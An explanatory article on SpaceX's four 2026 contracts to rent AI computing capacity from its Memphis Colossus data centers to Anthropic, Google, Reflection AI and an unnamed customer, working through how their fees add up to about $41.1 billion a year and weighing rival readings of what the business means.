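# SpaceX's contracts to rent out AI computing power: four deals worth $41.1 billion a year by September 2026

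## How SpaceX came to have data centers to rent

SpaceX is an American company that launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Since February 2026, it has also developed artificial intelligence. Between May and September 2026, it signed four large contracts to rent computing power to other AI developers, including Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. At full rates, they are worth about $41.1 billion a year, more than twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The rental business began with two data-center complexes in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built them to train its own Grok models, and SpaceX got them when it bought xAI.

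### Chips and megawatts

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed the first ones to draw video-game images. Large AI models use similar arithmetic, mostly multiplying huge grids of numbers, so GPUs suit them far better than a laptop's general-purpose processor does. Nvidia makes the GPUs in the Memphis data centers.

Developers of leading AI models wire together tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs in data centers that house, power and cool them. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as a building or group of nearby buildings that has a shared owner or operator and runs hardware specialized for AI. The industry calls the resulting capacity "compute". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company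 files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, uses the term to cover processors and the networking, storage and power systems around them.

Developers use compute for training and inference. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model captures the patterns in its training data. A big training run can take months, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so it helps to have as many as possible on one site with fast links between them. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users' questions, and it leaves the parameters fixed. A single request needs only a small group of chips, and an operator can spread requests over many sites. Inference still takes a lot of compute in total, partly because current models often reason at length before writing a short reply. Demand for training compute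 depends on a developer's research plans, while demand for inference depends on how many people use the product and how heavily. The same GPUs can do either job, so the chips that xAI bought to train Grok are useful to a company that wants to serve Claude.

The sources measure capacity sometimes in chips and sometimes in megawatts of electricity. A chip count shows what a customer is getting, but it can mislead because some chips are faster than others. The Nvidia B200s and B300s in the newer Memphis complex each do more than twice the work of the older H100, so analysts often convert counts into "H100-equivalents". A megawatt is a million watts, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt. Electricity matters because a developer with money can usually order more chips sooner than it can find the power to run them. SpaceX says the supply of power, together with buildings wired to receive it,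 determines how fast it can add compute.

SpaceX's own measure of capacity, "nameplate compute draw", is the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the power each one draws. A hypothetical site with 100,000 GPUs drawing 1.5 kilowatts each would have a nameplate compute draw of 150 megawatts. The measure excludes cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring, and it would be the same even if half the chips were idle.

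### Colossus and Colossus II

xAI got its first large data center quickly by not constructing a building. It took over the shell of an existing factory in Memphis, filled it with GPUs and had the first cluster of Colossus running in 122 days. The first cluster of Colossus II, a complex that straddles the state line between Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi, took 91 days. SpaceX sets these times beside an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center. That comparison is a bit generous to xAI, since the benchmark is for a new building on empty land and xAI's clock stopped when the first cluster came on, in premises that already stood.

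Outside estimates still show that Colossus grew unusually fast. Epoch AI estimates that it had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, making it the largest AI data center in the world, and twice that by February 2025. A site that Amazon runs for Anthropic overtook it in June 2025.

xAI brought both complexes online almost entirely with power it generated on site, rather than wait for the local grid to supply everything it needed. Large Tesla batteries smooth out the supply. For Colossus II, xAI put natural gas turbines just over the border in Mississippi, possibly because approval would come faster there, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

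Colossus II is now much larger than the original Colossus. As of August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it held the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and 946 megawatts of computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which ranked Colossus II second in the world in November. SpaceX's own figure for both complexes together is about 1.0 gigawatt. Because that figure dates from March and the two organizations measure power somewhat differently, subtracting Epoch AI's estimate from it does not give the size of the original Colossus.

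All of this was for Grok. When SpaceX filed its S-1 it was training the next version, Grok 5, at Colossus II.

### The merger, and what the AI business earned

On February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI and paid in shares. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so these valuations weren't set by bargaining between independent parties. SpaceX also gained the social network X, formerly Twitter, which xAI had bought in March 2025.

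The argument for buying xAI was about space. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, Gerut (2026) described Musk as pushing to put AI data centers in orbit, where a company that owns rockets would have an advantage. SpaceX hopes to start launching data center satellites as early as 2028. The first of its four contracts to rent out computers on the ground came three months after the merger.

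SpaceX reports xAI's old business as its "AI segment", which at the time of the share sale held the data centers, Grok and X. Because the merged companies had the same controlling owner, SpaceX restated its past accounts as if it had owned xAI and X all along. The segment's 2025 figures therefore cover a year when SpaceX did not yet own it. The capacity figures below come from SpaceX's original S-1, and the rest comes from the amended version.

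| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute at end of period (gigawatts) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Capital spending ($ million) | 463 | 5,633 | 12,727 | 7,723 |
| Revenue ($ million) | 2,961 | 2,620 | 3,201 | 818 |
| Operating loss ($ million) | 3,973 | 1,561 | 6,355 | 2,469 |

The 2023 loss is unusual because nearly all of it was a write-down of the Twitter brand. Capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips, came to about $26.5 billion in a little over three years, while revenue hardly changed.

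Most of that revenue did not come from AI in the usual sense. *Financial Review* (2026), a third-party summary of the S-1's accounts, splits the $3.2 billion of 2025 into $1,844 million from advertising on X and $1,357 million from "AI solutions and infrastructure". The second item includes subscriptions to both X and Grok, data licensing fees, and payments from developers who build on Grok, so Grok accounted for only part of it. SpaceX did not list GPU rental among the segment's sources of revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, the segment took in $818 million. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), that was about a third less than Twitter alone took in during the quarter before Musk bought it.

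Just over half of the segment's $9.6 billion in costs in 2025 went to research and development, which here mainly means training Grok. Research and development spending rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion in a year. Some of the increase paid for cloud computing capacity that xAI rented while it built its own.

Depreciation on GPUs contributed most to the increase. Depreciation spreads the price of a machine over the years it is expected to last. Across the AI segment, depreciation and a smaller amount for intangible assets came to $3.6 billion in 2025, more than half the size of the operating loss. A GPU loses value on the books at the same rate whether it is used to train Grok, used to answer questions or switched off. An owner with more chips than it can use saves little besides electricity by switching them off, so renting them out at almost any price improves its accounts.

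### How GPU rental works

The chips stay in the owner's building. The owner supplies the power, cooling and upkeep, and the customer's engineers connect over a network to run their own software. SpaceX calls this arrangement a "cloud services agreement". The customer pays a monthly fee for access to GPUs and the storage and networking needed to use them. In the Anthropic contract, the customer keeps all rights to its models and data.

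AI developers rent because they cannot build data centers fast enough. In *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Sean Cray, an analyst at the ratings agency Moody's, argues that demand for compute keeps outrunning supply and a large data center can take years to build, so an owner with chips ready today can charge a premium. Many new data centers could ease the shortage and erode that premium.

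Amazon, Microsoft and Google have rented out general-purpose computing for many years, with GPUs as one product among hundreds. The AI boom also produced companies called neoclouds, whose main business is renting out GPUs. CoreWeave is the best known. SpaceX does not fit neatly into either group. It rents out as many GPUs as a large neocloud, but it also trains its own model, which competes with its tenants' models for users and could one day compete with the tenants for the chips.

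Reports on these contracts usually multiply the monthly fee by twelve. Quiroz-Gutierrez did this with Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month and Google's $920 million and got about $26 billion, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025. The sum is right, but it is an annual rate, which readers can easily mistake for money earned or promised.

The Anthropic contract has a cheaper opening stretch (the "ramp") and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, so it could bring in less than its annual rate. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $100 million a month from October 1, or $1.2 billion a year, with the fee halved for the first two months while the owner is still switching chips on. By December 31 the owner has earned $200 million. If the customer gives 90 days' notice that day, the owner collects roughly another $300 million before the contract ends. The total is about $500 million, and neither side has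 broken the contract.

### The share sale of June 2026

Outsiders know terms like these mainly because SpaceX decided to go public. A company that goes public in the United States must describe its business, risks and important contracts in a filing called an S-1. SpaceX filed its first public version on May 20, 2026, within weeks of signing with Anthropic, and an amended one on June 1.

SpaceX priced its initial public offering at $135 a share on June 11 (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026), and trading opened on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. Fortune (2026) had calculated that this price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, and expected the offering to be the largest in history. When the sale closed on June 15, SpaceX had sold 638,888,888 shares, including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, for about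 $85.7 billion before expenses (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). It had told investors to expect heavy spending on compute, and that this spending would take several years to produce steady profits.

An S-1 is a sales document, full of phrases like "industry-leading", and the regulator does not vouch for its accuracy. But people who bought the company's shares can sue if it misstates an important fact, so the fees, dates and notice periods are more trustworthy than the promotional language. SpaceX also changed some details between versions. In the May version, it wrote that either party could end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice, and gave no number of chips. In the June amendment, it gave the number as about 325,000 GPUs and added that the parties can give notice only after an initial three months.

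## The four contracts and how they add up to $41.1 billion

SpaceX disclosed the four contracts one at a time between May 6 and September 10, 2026. It gave a monthly fee, a start date and an end date for each of the first three. For the fourth, it gave only a fee and a start date, and did not name the customer. The table shows the terms as SpaceX first disclosed them, before Anthropic made a larger commitment.

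| | Anthropic | Google | Reflection AI | Unnamed customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of disclosure | May 6 (fee on May 20) | June 5 | June 22 | September 10 |
| Site | Colossus and Colossus II | Colossus complexes, split not public | Colossus II | Not public |
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 | GB300s, number not given | Not public |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million | $150 million | $1.11 billion |
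| Ramp at a lower fee | May and June 2026 | Through September 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| Full fee from | July 2026 | October 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| End date | May 2029 | June 2029 | December 2029 | Not public |
| Annual rate | $15.0 billion | $11.04 billion | $1.8 billion | $13.3 billion |

### Anthropic

Anthropic and SpaceX announced their deal on May 6 without giving a price. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that Anthropic was to get more than 300 megawatts of capacity at the original Colossus in Memphis, which Anthropic said would let it raise the usage limits on its products. SpaceX published the price two weeks later in its S-1. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramps up, according to the passage quoted on a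 blog by the software developer Willison (2026).

The deal in the S-1 was also bigger than the one announced in May. It covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus and Colossus II. Some sources still use an older figure of "more than 220,000". For example, Basenor's *SpaceX Lands $13.3B/Year AI Compute Deal Starting December 2026* (2026), a news post by a seller of Tesla accessories, gives it next to the 300 megawatts from the May announcement. Judging from the two totals, the 220,000 GPUs are most likely the ones at the original Colossus, and the other 105,000 or so are at Colossus II.

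SpaceX did not give the size of the opening discount in that passage, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. On the August 4 results call, finance chief Bret Johnsen said the new cloud services agreements had added $1.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter (SpaceX, 2026). Nearly all of it probably came from Anthropic, since Reflection AI's payments began on July 1 and Johnsen described Google's capacity as still to come. Two months at the full fee would have been $2.5 billion, so Anthropic paid about 64% of that during the ramp, assuming SpaceX booked the revenue as Anthropic paid it.

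The full fee applies for 35 months, from July 2026 to May 2029, and totals $43.75 billion. Including the ramp, the contract is worth about $45 billion if both sides stay to the end, the same total that Basenor reports.

### Google and Reflection AI

SpaceX disclosed the Google contract in a filing on June 5, a week before its shares began trading. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Over those 33 months, the payments total about $30.4 billion. Virginia Business reported from the same filing that Google gets about 110,000 GPUs, along with general-purpose processors, memory and other components, and pays a lower fee while the capacity ramps up through September. Google's full monthly fee is almost three-quarters of Anthropic's, for about a third as many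 GPUs. Newer chips might partly explain the higher price per GPU.

The two contracts also differ in how ready the hardware was. Anthropic began paying in the month it signed, for chips that SpaceX had installed for Grok and already had running. Google signed a month later, in June, for capacity due by the end of September. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, estimates that 110,000 GPUs need about a fifth of a gigawatt and argues that SpaceX would have to bring a new cluster of power and cooling online within four months to supply them. If that is right, "renting out spare capacity" describes the Anthropic deal much better than the Google one.

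On June 22, SpaceX disclosed a far smaller contract with Reflection AI, an American startup that develops AI models. Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for access to Nvidia GB300s at Colossus II. A GB300 combines B300 GPUs, the type already in use there, with a general-purpose Nvidia processor. Basenor names the chip but does not report how many Reflection AI gets.

Reports differ on when the payments started. Basenor gives July 1, 2026, while The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) gives June. The contract's total value of $6.3 billion shows that July is correct. July 2026 through December 2029 is 42 months, and 42 payments of $150 million make exactly $6.3 billion. A June start would add another $150 million. A lower fee in the early months would bring the total below $6.3 billion, so Reflection AI seems to have owed the full fee from the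 first month.

### The unnamed customer

Johnsen disclosed the fourth contract at a Goldman Sachs technology conference for investors on September 10. Johnsen said SpaceX had closed another "hosting deal" earlier that month that would bring in $1.11 billion a month from December 1. The News International reported that Johnsen did not name the customer, which led to speculation about OpenAI and others.

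The new contract is probably for GPU rental as well, because on the August call Johnsen used "hosting deals" for the contracts with Anthropic and the others. In the data-center business, "hosting" can also mean leasing space and power to a customer that brings its own chips, at much lower fees per megawatt.

This contract has the second-largest monthly fee of the four. It is the only one whose total value outsiders can't calculate, because SpaceX gave no end date. It could run for three years, like Anthropic's and Google's, or for much less.

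It is also unclear whether this contract was really the fourth. On August 4, five weeks before the conference, SpaceX told analysts that in the first few weeks of the third quarter it had contracted an additional $6.7 billion of cloud services revenue over six months, with capacity increasing from October. Spread evenly, that is about $1.12 billion a month, almost exactly the fee Johnsen announced in September.

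Despite the match, the dates don't fit a single contract. SpaceX had signed the six-month business by early August and closed the conference deal in September, and one starts in October and the other in December. The customer may have renegotiated and taken a later start. Or an existing customer may have taken more capacity for half a year, in which case there was no new name to announce. The $6.7 billion could also combine several small deals; the JPMorgan analyst who asked about it on the call spoke of "deals", in the plural.

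The News International reported that SpaceX's compute contracts run for about six months with exit options, which fits the August description and none of the three-year deals. This is another hint that there is a single contract, but a weak one, because the same article wrongly describes Anthropic as paying SpaceX to use Claude, which is Anthropic's own model.

If the six-month business is separate and was running at its average rate in December, SpaceX's compute rentals that month would come to about $54.5 billion a year. The usual figure of $41.1 billion is about a quarter below that.

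### The sum

The four annual rates are:

- Anthropic: $1.25 billion × 12 = $15.0 billion
- Google: $0.92 billion × 12 = $11.04 billion
- Reflection AI: $0.15 billion × 12 = $1.8 billion
- Unnamed customer: $1.11 billion × 12 = $13.32 billion, usually rounded to $13.3 billion

The four contracts add up to $41.14 billion a year, or about $41.1 billion, when the last figure is rounded before adding. If it isn't, the total is $41.16 billion, which rounds to $41.2 billion.

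Most of the smaller totals in the press are older and count fewer contracts. The total of about $26 billion covers only Anthropic and Google, and the total of about $28 billion adds Reflection AI. A Basenor post gives both $28 billion and $41.1 billion as the total for all four contracts, apparently because someone updated the top of the post and left an older number further down.

The four contracts are worth $41.1 billion a year, almost thirteen times the AI segment's revenue in 2025. Nearly a third of that amount comes from one contract, about which SpaceX has disclosed only two facts.

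### When the full rate applies

The contracts started at different times, so SpaceX could not collect all four full fees in the same month before December 2026. The next table shows what the customers owe each month, in billions of dollars, if everything runs on schedule.

| 2026 | Anthropic | Google | Reflection AI | Unnamed customer | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | Reduced fee | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 0.8 |
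| July to September | 1.25 | Reduced fee | 0.15 | 0 | 1.40, plus Google's reduced fee |
| October and November | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0 | 2.32 |
| December | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 1.11 | 3.43 |

The first row is based on spreading the $1.6 billion of second-quarter revenue over two months, assuming Google had paid nothing by the end of June. The rows add up to about $13.9 billion for 2026, roughly a third of $41.1 billion, not counting anything Google paid before October. The first calendar year in which SpaceX could earn the full amount is 2027, and only if all four customers stay all year and none gets a discount. Anthropic's contract ends in May 2029, so all four can overlap at full fees for at most 30 months.

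The three contracts with known end dates would pay about $82 billion if they ran to the end. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from these three, which are the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter. The figure is most likely lower because customers can leave early, so most of the later payments are not firm commitments.

The fourth contract's December 1 start was still only a date Johnsen had given in September. SpaceX's most recent results, published in October, run to the end of September. Its fourth-quarter accounts will be the first to include any payment from the unnamed customer, and that quarter ends on December 31.

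More contracts could raise the total above $41.1 billion. Basenor reported that Sawyer Merritt, a commentator who follows Musk's companies, expected further deals unless SpaceX kept new capacity for itself. In July, SpaceX was also rumored to be in talks with the Pentagon about a compute contract worth billions of dollars.

### Who first gave the total

It is unclear whether SpaceX ever stated the $41.1 billion figure. ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026), a Russian-language report published four days after the conference, cites the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics and reports that Johnsen told the audience yearly revenue from renting out AI capacity had reached $41.1 billion. Basenor instead links the figure to a post by Merritt on X. The News International lists the four fees and adds them up to more than $3.4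 billion a month, but doesn't attribute any total to Johnsen.

The $41.1 billion figure more likely came from Merritt, or someone else doing the same addition, than from Johnsen. Basenor's only listed source is a Merritt post from September 10, timestamped a little over an hour after the scheduled start of Johnsen's talk, which SpaceX (2026) had announced to investors in August. ServerNews was repeating another outlet's account, and its wording can't be literally right. Revenue had not "reached" $41.1 billion in September, because Google did not yet owe its full fee and the unnamed customer owed nothing. The attribution to Johnsen is still possible, since a finance chief might say that contracts had reached that level and a reporter might then shorten the statement. SpaceX promised a replay of the talk, which would show whether Johnsen gave the figure.

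SpaceX is a listed company, so if its finance chief gave the total, investors could treat it as the company's own account of its rental business. If Merritt added it up, it covers only the contracts Merritt knew about, and the unexplained $6.7 billion is a reason to wonder whether there were others.

### Grok, X and Cursor

The $41.1 billion covers only rented compute, not the AI segment's revenue from Grok and X. The segment's second-quarter revenue was $2.56 billion, including $1.6 billion from the new cloud agreements. The rest, a little under $1 billion, was not much more than the segment's total revenue in the first quarter.

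Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, rented GPUs from SpaceX under an agreement that is not one of the four. SpaceX then agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. Before the purchase, Anysphere's rent was revenue from an outside customer. Once SpaceX owns the company, any rent moves money between two parts of the same group, so the group's accounts cancel it out. From then on, Cursor adds to revenue only what its own users pay.

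This makes it hard to check the $41.1 billion against SpaceX's reported results. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, put third-quarter AI revenue at $7.6 billion, almost three times the previous quarter's, and credited computing leases, Cursor and Grok. At full fees, Anthropic and Reflection AI would have paid $4.2 billion of that. The remaining $3.4 billion or so would have to come from Google's reduced fee, Cursor, Grok, X and anything else in the segment, but the total does not show how much each brought in. Multiplying $7.6 billion by four gives about $30 billion a year, which is not comparable with the $41.1 billion because the quarter's revenue includes businesses outside the four contracts and came before two of those contracts reached their full fees.

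On the August call, Johnsen and Musk said they expected SpaceX to reach $100 billion of "annualized revenue run rate" by the end of 2026. That figure is the revenue they expected for December multiplied by twelve, so it has the same weakness as the contracts' annual rate. It covers the whole company, including rockets and Starlink. The News International calls it a revenue goal, which makes it sound like the year's sales, but SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter was only $7.8 billion.

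To reach a $100 billion annual rate, SpaceX would need about $8.3 billion of revenue in December. The four contracts would supply $3.43 billion, or about 41%. Everything else SpaceX sold in the second quarter brought in roughly $2.1 billion a month, for a total of $5.5 billion. The remaining $2.8 billion a month would have to come from Cursor, growth in Starlink and the other businesses, and any compute contracts beyond the four. Even before the September deal, Musk told analysts that the $100 billion was "not a question mark" and that SpaceX would get there if it "basically did nothing". If the $6.7 billion of six-month business is separate from the fourth contract, it would cover $1.1 billion of the monthly gap, which would help explain his confidence.

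## Three views of what the contracts mean

In a July 2026 interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez, Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether SpaceX's rental business was "a one-off thing that is not your main line of business" or would become a permanent part of the company. Tayur left the question open, but people who answer it mostly take one of three views. Some think that renting out compute is a lasting business and may become SpaceX's main one. Others think SpaceX is renting out spare chips temporarily and still cares most about its own models. The harshest view is that SpaceX rents out compute because it has fallen behind in AI, and now depends on income it would lose if its tenants left.

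These views overlap. Several people who expect the rentals to last also think Grok has lost, and Musk has supplied evidence for all three.

### A lasting business

On May 20, the day SpaceX published its S-1, Musk wrote on X that the Anthropic deal showed SpaceX "offering AI compute as a service at significant scale". Moss's *Musk* (2026), an article for the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, quotes Musk as adding that SpaceX was talking to other companies about doing the same. According to Glitchwire, Musk also said in the post that he expected to serve AI "at extremely high scale" over time, especially once SpaceX had data centers in orbit.

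SpaceX signed three more contracts in under four months. According to The Information, it also held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft. The Information's article, *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, describes Musk as having embraced the business after some initial reluctance. Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of computing power, so its interest would suggest that even the big cloud companies were short of it.

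The business can last only if the shortage does. On the August 4 results call, the JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked whether SpaceX could keep charging premium prices. Musk replied that the limiting factor was memory chips, whose output was growing by about 20% a year while demand grew by 200% or more, so prices should rise. If he is right, competitors can't undercut SpaceX just by building more data centers, because there won't be enough memory for the GPUs to fill them. But Musk gave those growth rates off the cuff and cited no source. They also describe the market in August 2026, and the contracts run to 2029.

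Some outsiders reached a similar conclusion within days of the Anthropic announcement. The market research firm IDC (2026) argued that Colossus gave SpaceX a scarce asset that could serve more than its own models. Dessai, a commentator quoted in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), said the race to develop models "might already be over" and the real opportunity was in infrastructure. Jennifer Pruitt, a portfolio manager at Liberty Street, said in the same article that the AI race was also about compute, power and the ability to build at scale. Liberty Street invests in SpaceX, so Pruitt had a reason to favor the deal.

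Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) argued that leasing computers for AI earns much better profit margins than selling AI directly. The column cited estimates that Anthropic would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, had estimated $3 billion to $4 billion, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit. He expected that much profit because SpaceX had already paid for the data center and had little left to buy except electricity and staff. Both estimates came before SpaceX disclosed the larger contract, at $15 billion a year.

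SpaceX also had a reason to present the rentals as permanent. Investors were paying roughly twice as much for each dollar of expected profit at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon as at Boeing and Lockheed Martin (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*). A company about to sell shares would rather have investors compare it with the big cloud providers than with makers of aircraft and rockets.

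Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, doubted that the comparison with Amazon would hold. He told Roytburg that governments and large companies choose data centers by location, energy cost and protection against failures, and that one huge site in Memphis can't match Amazon's worldwide network. This is a good reason to doubt that SpaceX will soon rival Amazon's cloud, but it is a weaker objection to SpaceX's current business, which serves AI developers that want GPUs in bulk (Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI).

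### The $100 billion target and the longer forecasts

Johnsen's target of a $100 billion annual revenue rate by December 2026 is the number people cite most often as proof that SpaceX has a new main business. When asked to break down the target on the August call, Johnsen said all three of the company's segments would contribute, and cloud services would contribute the most.

SpaceX kept the target when it reported third-quarter results in October. The research firm Dolphin Research, writing in 虎嗅网's *SpaceX三季度营收145.8亿美元超预期，AI算力租赁收入占比首次过半* (2026), a Chinese business site, thought SpaceX was almost certain to meet it and offered this breakdown in annual rates:

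- Five hosting customers: $54.5 billion
- Cursor: $6 billion to $8 billion
- Grok: $8 billion
- Starlink and the space business: $30 billion

The parts add up to between $98.5 billion and $100.5 billion, with more than half from rentals. The rental figure matches the total for the four contracts plus the six-month business that SpaceX mentioned in August, so Dolphin Research evidently treats that business as a fifth customer. It may have learned this from SpaceX or simply added the published numbers.

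Other analysts also raised their forecasts after the August results. Patra and Kapadia (2026) reported in *SpaceX postQ*, an S&P Global note, that the average forecast for SpaceX's 2026 AI revenue rose by 25% and the average forecast for AI capital spending rose by 39%. They wrote that management expected cloud services to remain the largest contributor to near-term growth.

Forecasts for later years are far larger, and they don't all measure the same thing.

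| Forecaster | When made | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' average | August 2026 | Whole company, 2026 revenue | $45.9 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | Before the June 2026 share sale | AI revenue by the end of the decade | $322 billion |
| Musk | August 2026 | Whole company, 2030 revenue | $1 trillion |
| Musk | October 2026 | Whole company, annual rate at the end of 2027 | $500 billion to $1 trillion |

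Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX had moved its projection of $1 trillion in revenue forward from 2031 to 2030, with a "non-zero chance" of 2029. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) calculated that this meant growing roughly tenfold in four years. That is correct only if growth is measured from the $100 billion rate; from the revenue analysts expect for 2026, it is nearly 22-fold.

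The Goldman Sachs figure of $322 billion comes from *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026). Curry argued that SpaceX was unlikely to reach it on its current AI software revenue unless it became, in effect, the largest neocloud in the world. Musk guessed in August that Nvidia's next generation of chips would earn $30 to $50 per watt. He seems to have meant per year, since Google's contract works out at about $55 per watt a year, using the newsletter estimate that its chips need a fifth of a gigawatt. At $30 to $50 per watt a year, SpaceX would have to rent out roughly 6 to 11 gigawatts to earn $322 billion. It had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June, for tenants and Grok together.

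Musk expects to have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027, so by his estimate Goldman Sachs's forecast is achievable even if Grok never catches up. Dolphin Research did a similar calculation for the October forecast and found that if SpaceX added 10 gigawatts in 2027 and rented them out at current prices, its annual rate would be at least $515 billion. It also said SpaceX would need the financing, orders and prices all at the same time.

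These numbers don't show whether the business will last. An annual rate based on December counts a contract that ends in January the same as one that runs for a decade. When Johnsen announced the $100 billion target, the example of new business was the six-month, $6.7 billion deal beginning in October 2026. That revenue will end by spring unless the customer renews. SpaceX could therefore meet its target and still be renting out much less computing power a year later.

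### Spare capacity, for a while

SpaceX's S-1 filing supports a more modest account. It described the Anthropic deal as an opportunity to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. On this reading, SpaceX is renting out spare capacity until it needs it for its own work.

Musk took this line in late May, after the S-1 led people to ask whether xAI was giving up. Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) reports that Musk called the Anthropic deal short-term and wrote, "We might need it back at some point." On whether xAI would have the best AI, Musk wrote, "I will never give up. Never." Musk also compared xAI with the young SpaceX, which had achieved "nothing of note" after three years and been written off as dead after six, and asked critics to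 look again in three years.

The S-1 gives a reason SpaceX would want the chips back. SpaceX wrote that the quality of AI for complex reasoning and agents depends directly on the amount of compute behind it. A company that believes this can't rent out most of its chips forever and still expect to have the best model. The 90-day exit also fits this view because, as Tayur noted, it lets SpaceX reclaim its chips if Grok suddenly needs more.

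SpaceX has also kept spending on its own AI. It released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and on the August call Musk said two more versions would follow within about a month and Grok 5 by the end of the year. When Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, explained why the company was adding compute, she listed Grok's needs before those of Google and Anthropic. SpaceX also paid $60 billion for the maker of Cursor, which would be an odd purchase if it only wanted to rent out computing power.

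A company can rent out spare data center capacity without giving up on building its own AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders in May that Meta could sell cloud computing if it ended up with more data centers than it needed. Companies that build ahead of demand will sometimes have spare chips, and it makes sense to rent them out.

SpaceX's behavior has fitted this account less and less. Curry writes that when the Anthropic deal became public, Musk denied that weak demand for Grok had left large amounts of spare capacity, and said that Colossus II would serve only Grok and SpaceX's other AI tools. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) also reported that xAI would keep running there. But the terms SpaceX disclosed that month already gave Anthropic some chips at Colossus II, and in June SpaceX rented more of the site to Reflection AI. The Google contract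 probably required new construction. Even in the S-1, alongside the passage about unused capacity, SpaceX said it expected to sign more such contracts.

It is also unclear how much SpaceX would want the original Colossus back. Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had struggled to link it to its other data centers because of signal delays and mismatched chips, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). If SpaceX rented it out for that reason, the chips were spare because they were awkward to use for Grok, and Grok's growth would not change that. The problem matters less for inference, which was Anthropic's main planned use for the capacity, according to The Deep Dive.

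### Behind in AI, with tenants who could leave

Musk has said much the same as SpaceX's critics. On November 23, 2026, the New York Times reported that he had told employees that SpaceX was behind Anthropic, OpenAI and others in AI, and that it would earn more by renting compute to competitors than by using all of it for its own products. 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, says Musk posted data showing the gap in a group chat with hundreds of the AI division's engineers, and required some of them to justify their GPU use every week. In August, he briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", a name that IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) also reports. He warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job.

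The group chat's name is weak evidence of SpaceX's strategy, because Musk changed it only briefly, while pushing engineers to work harder, and may have meant it as a taunt. His argument to staff is better evidence. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports him saying that what matters most is how much money each chip earns, not benchmark scores, and that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting out their computing power. By that reasoning, SpaceX seems to be renting out computing power because its own products don't earn enough to cover the cost of its chips.

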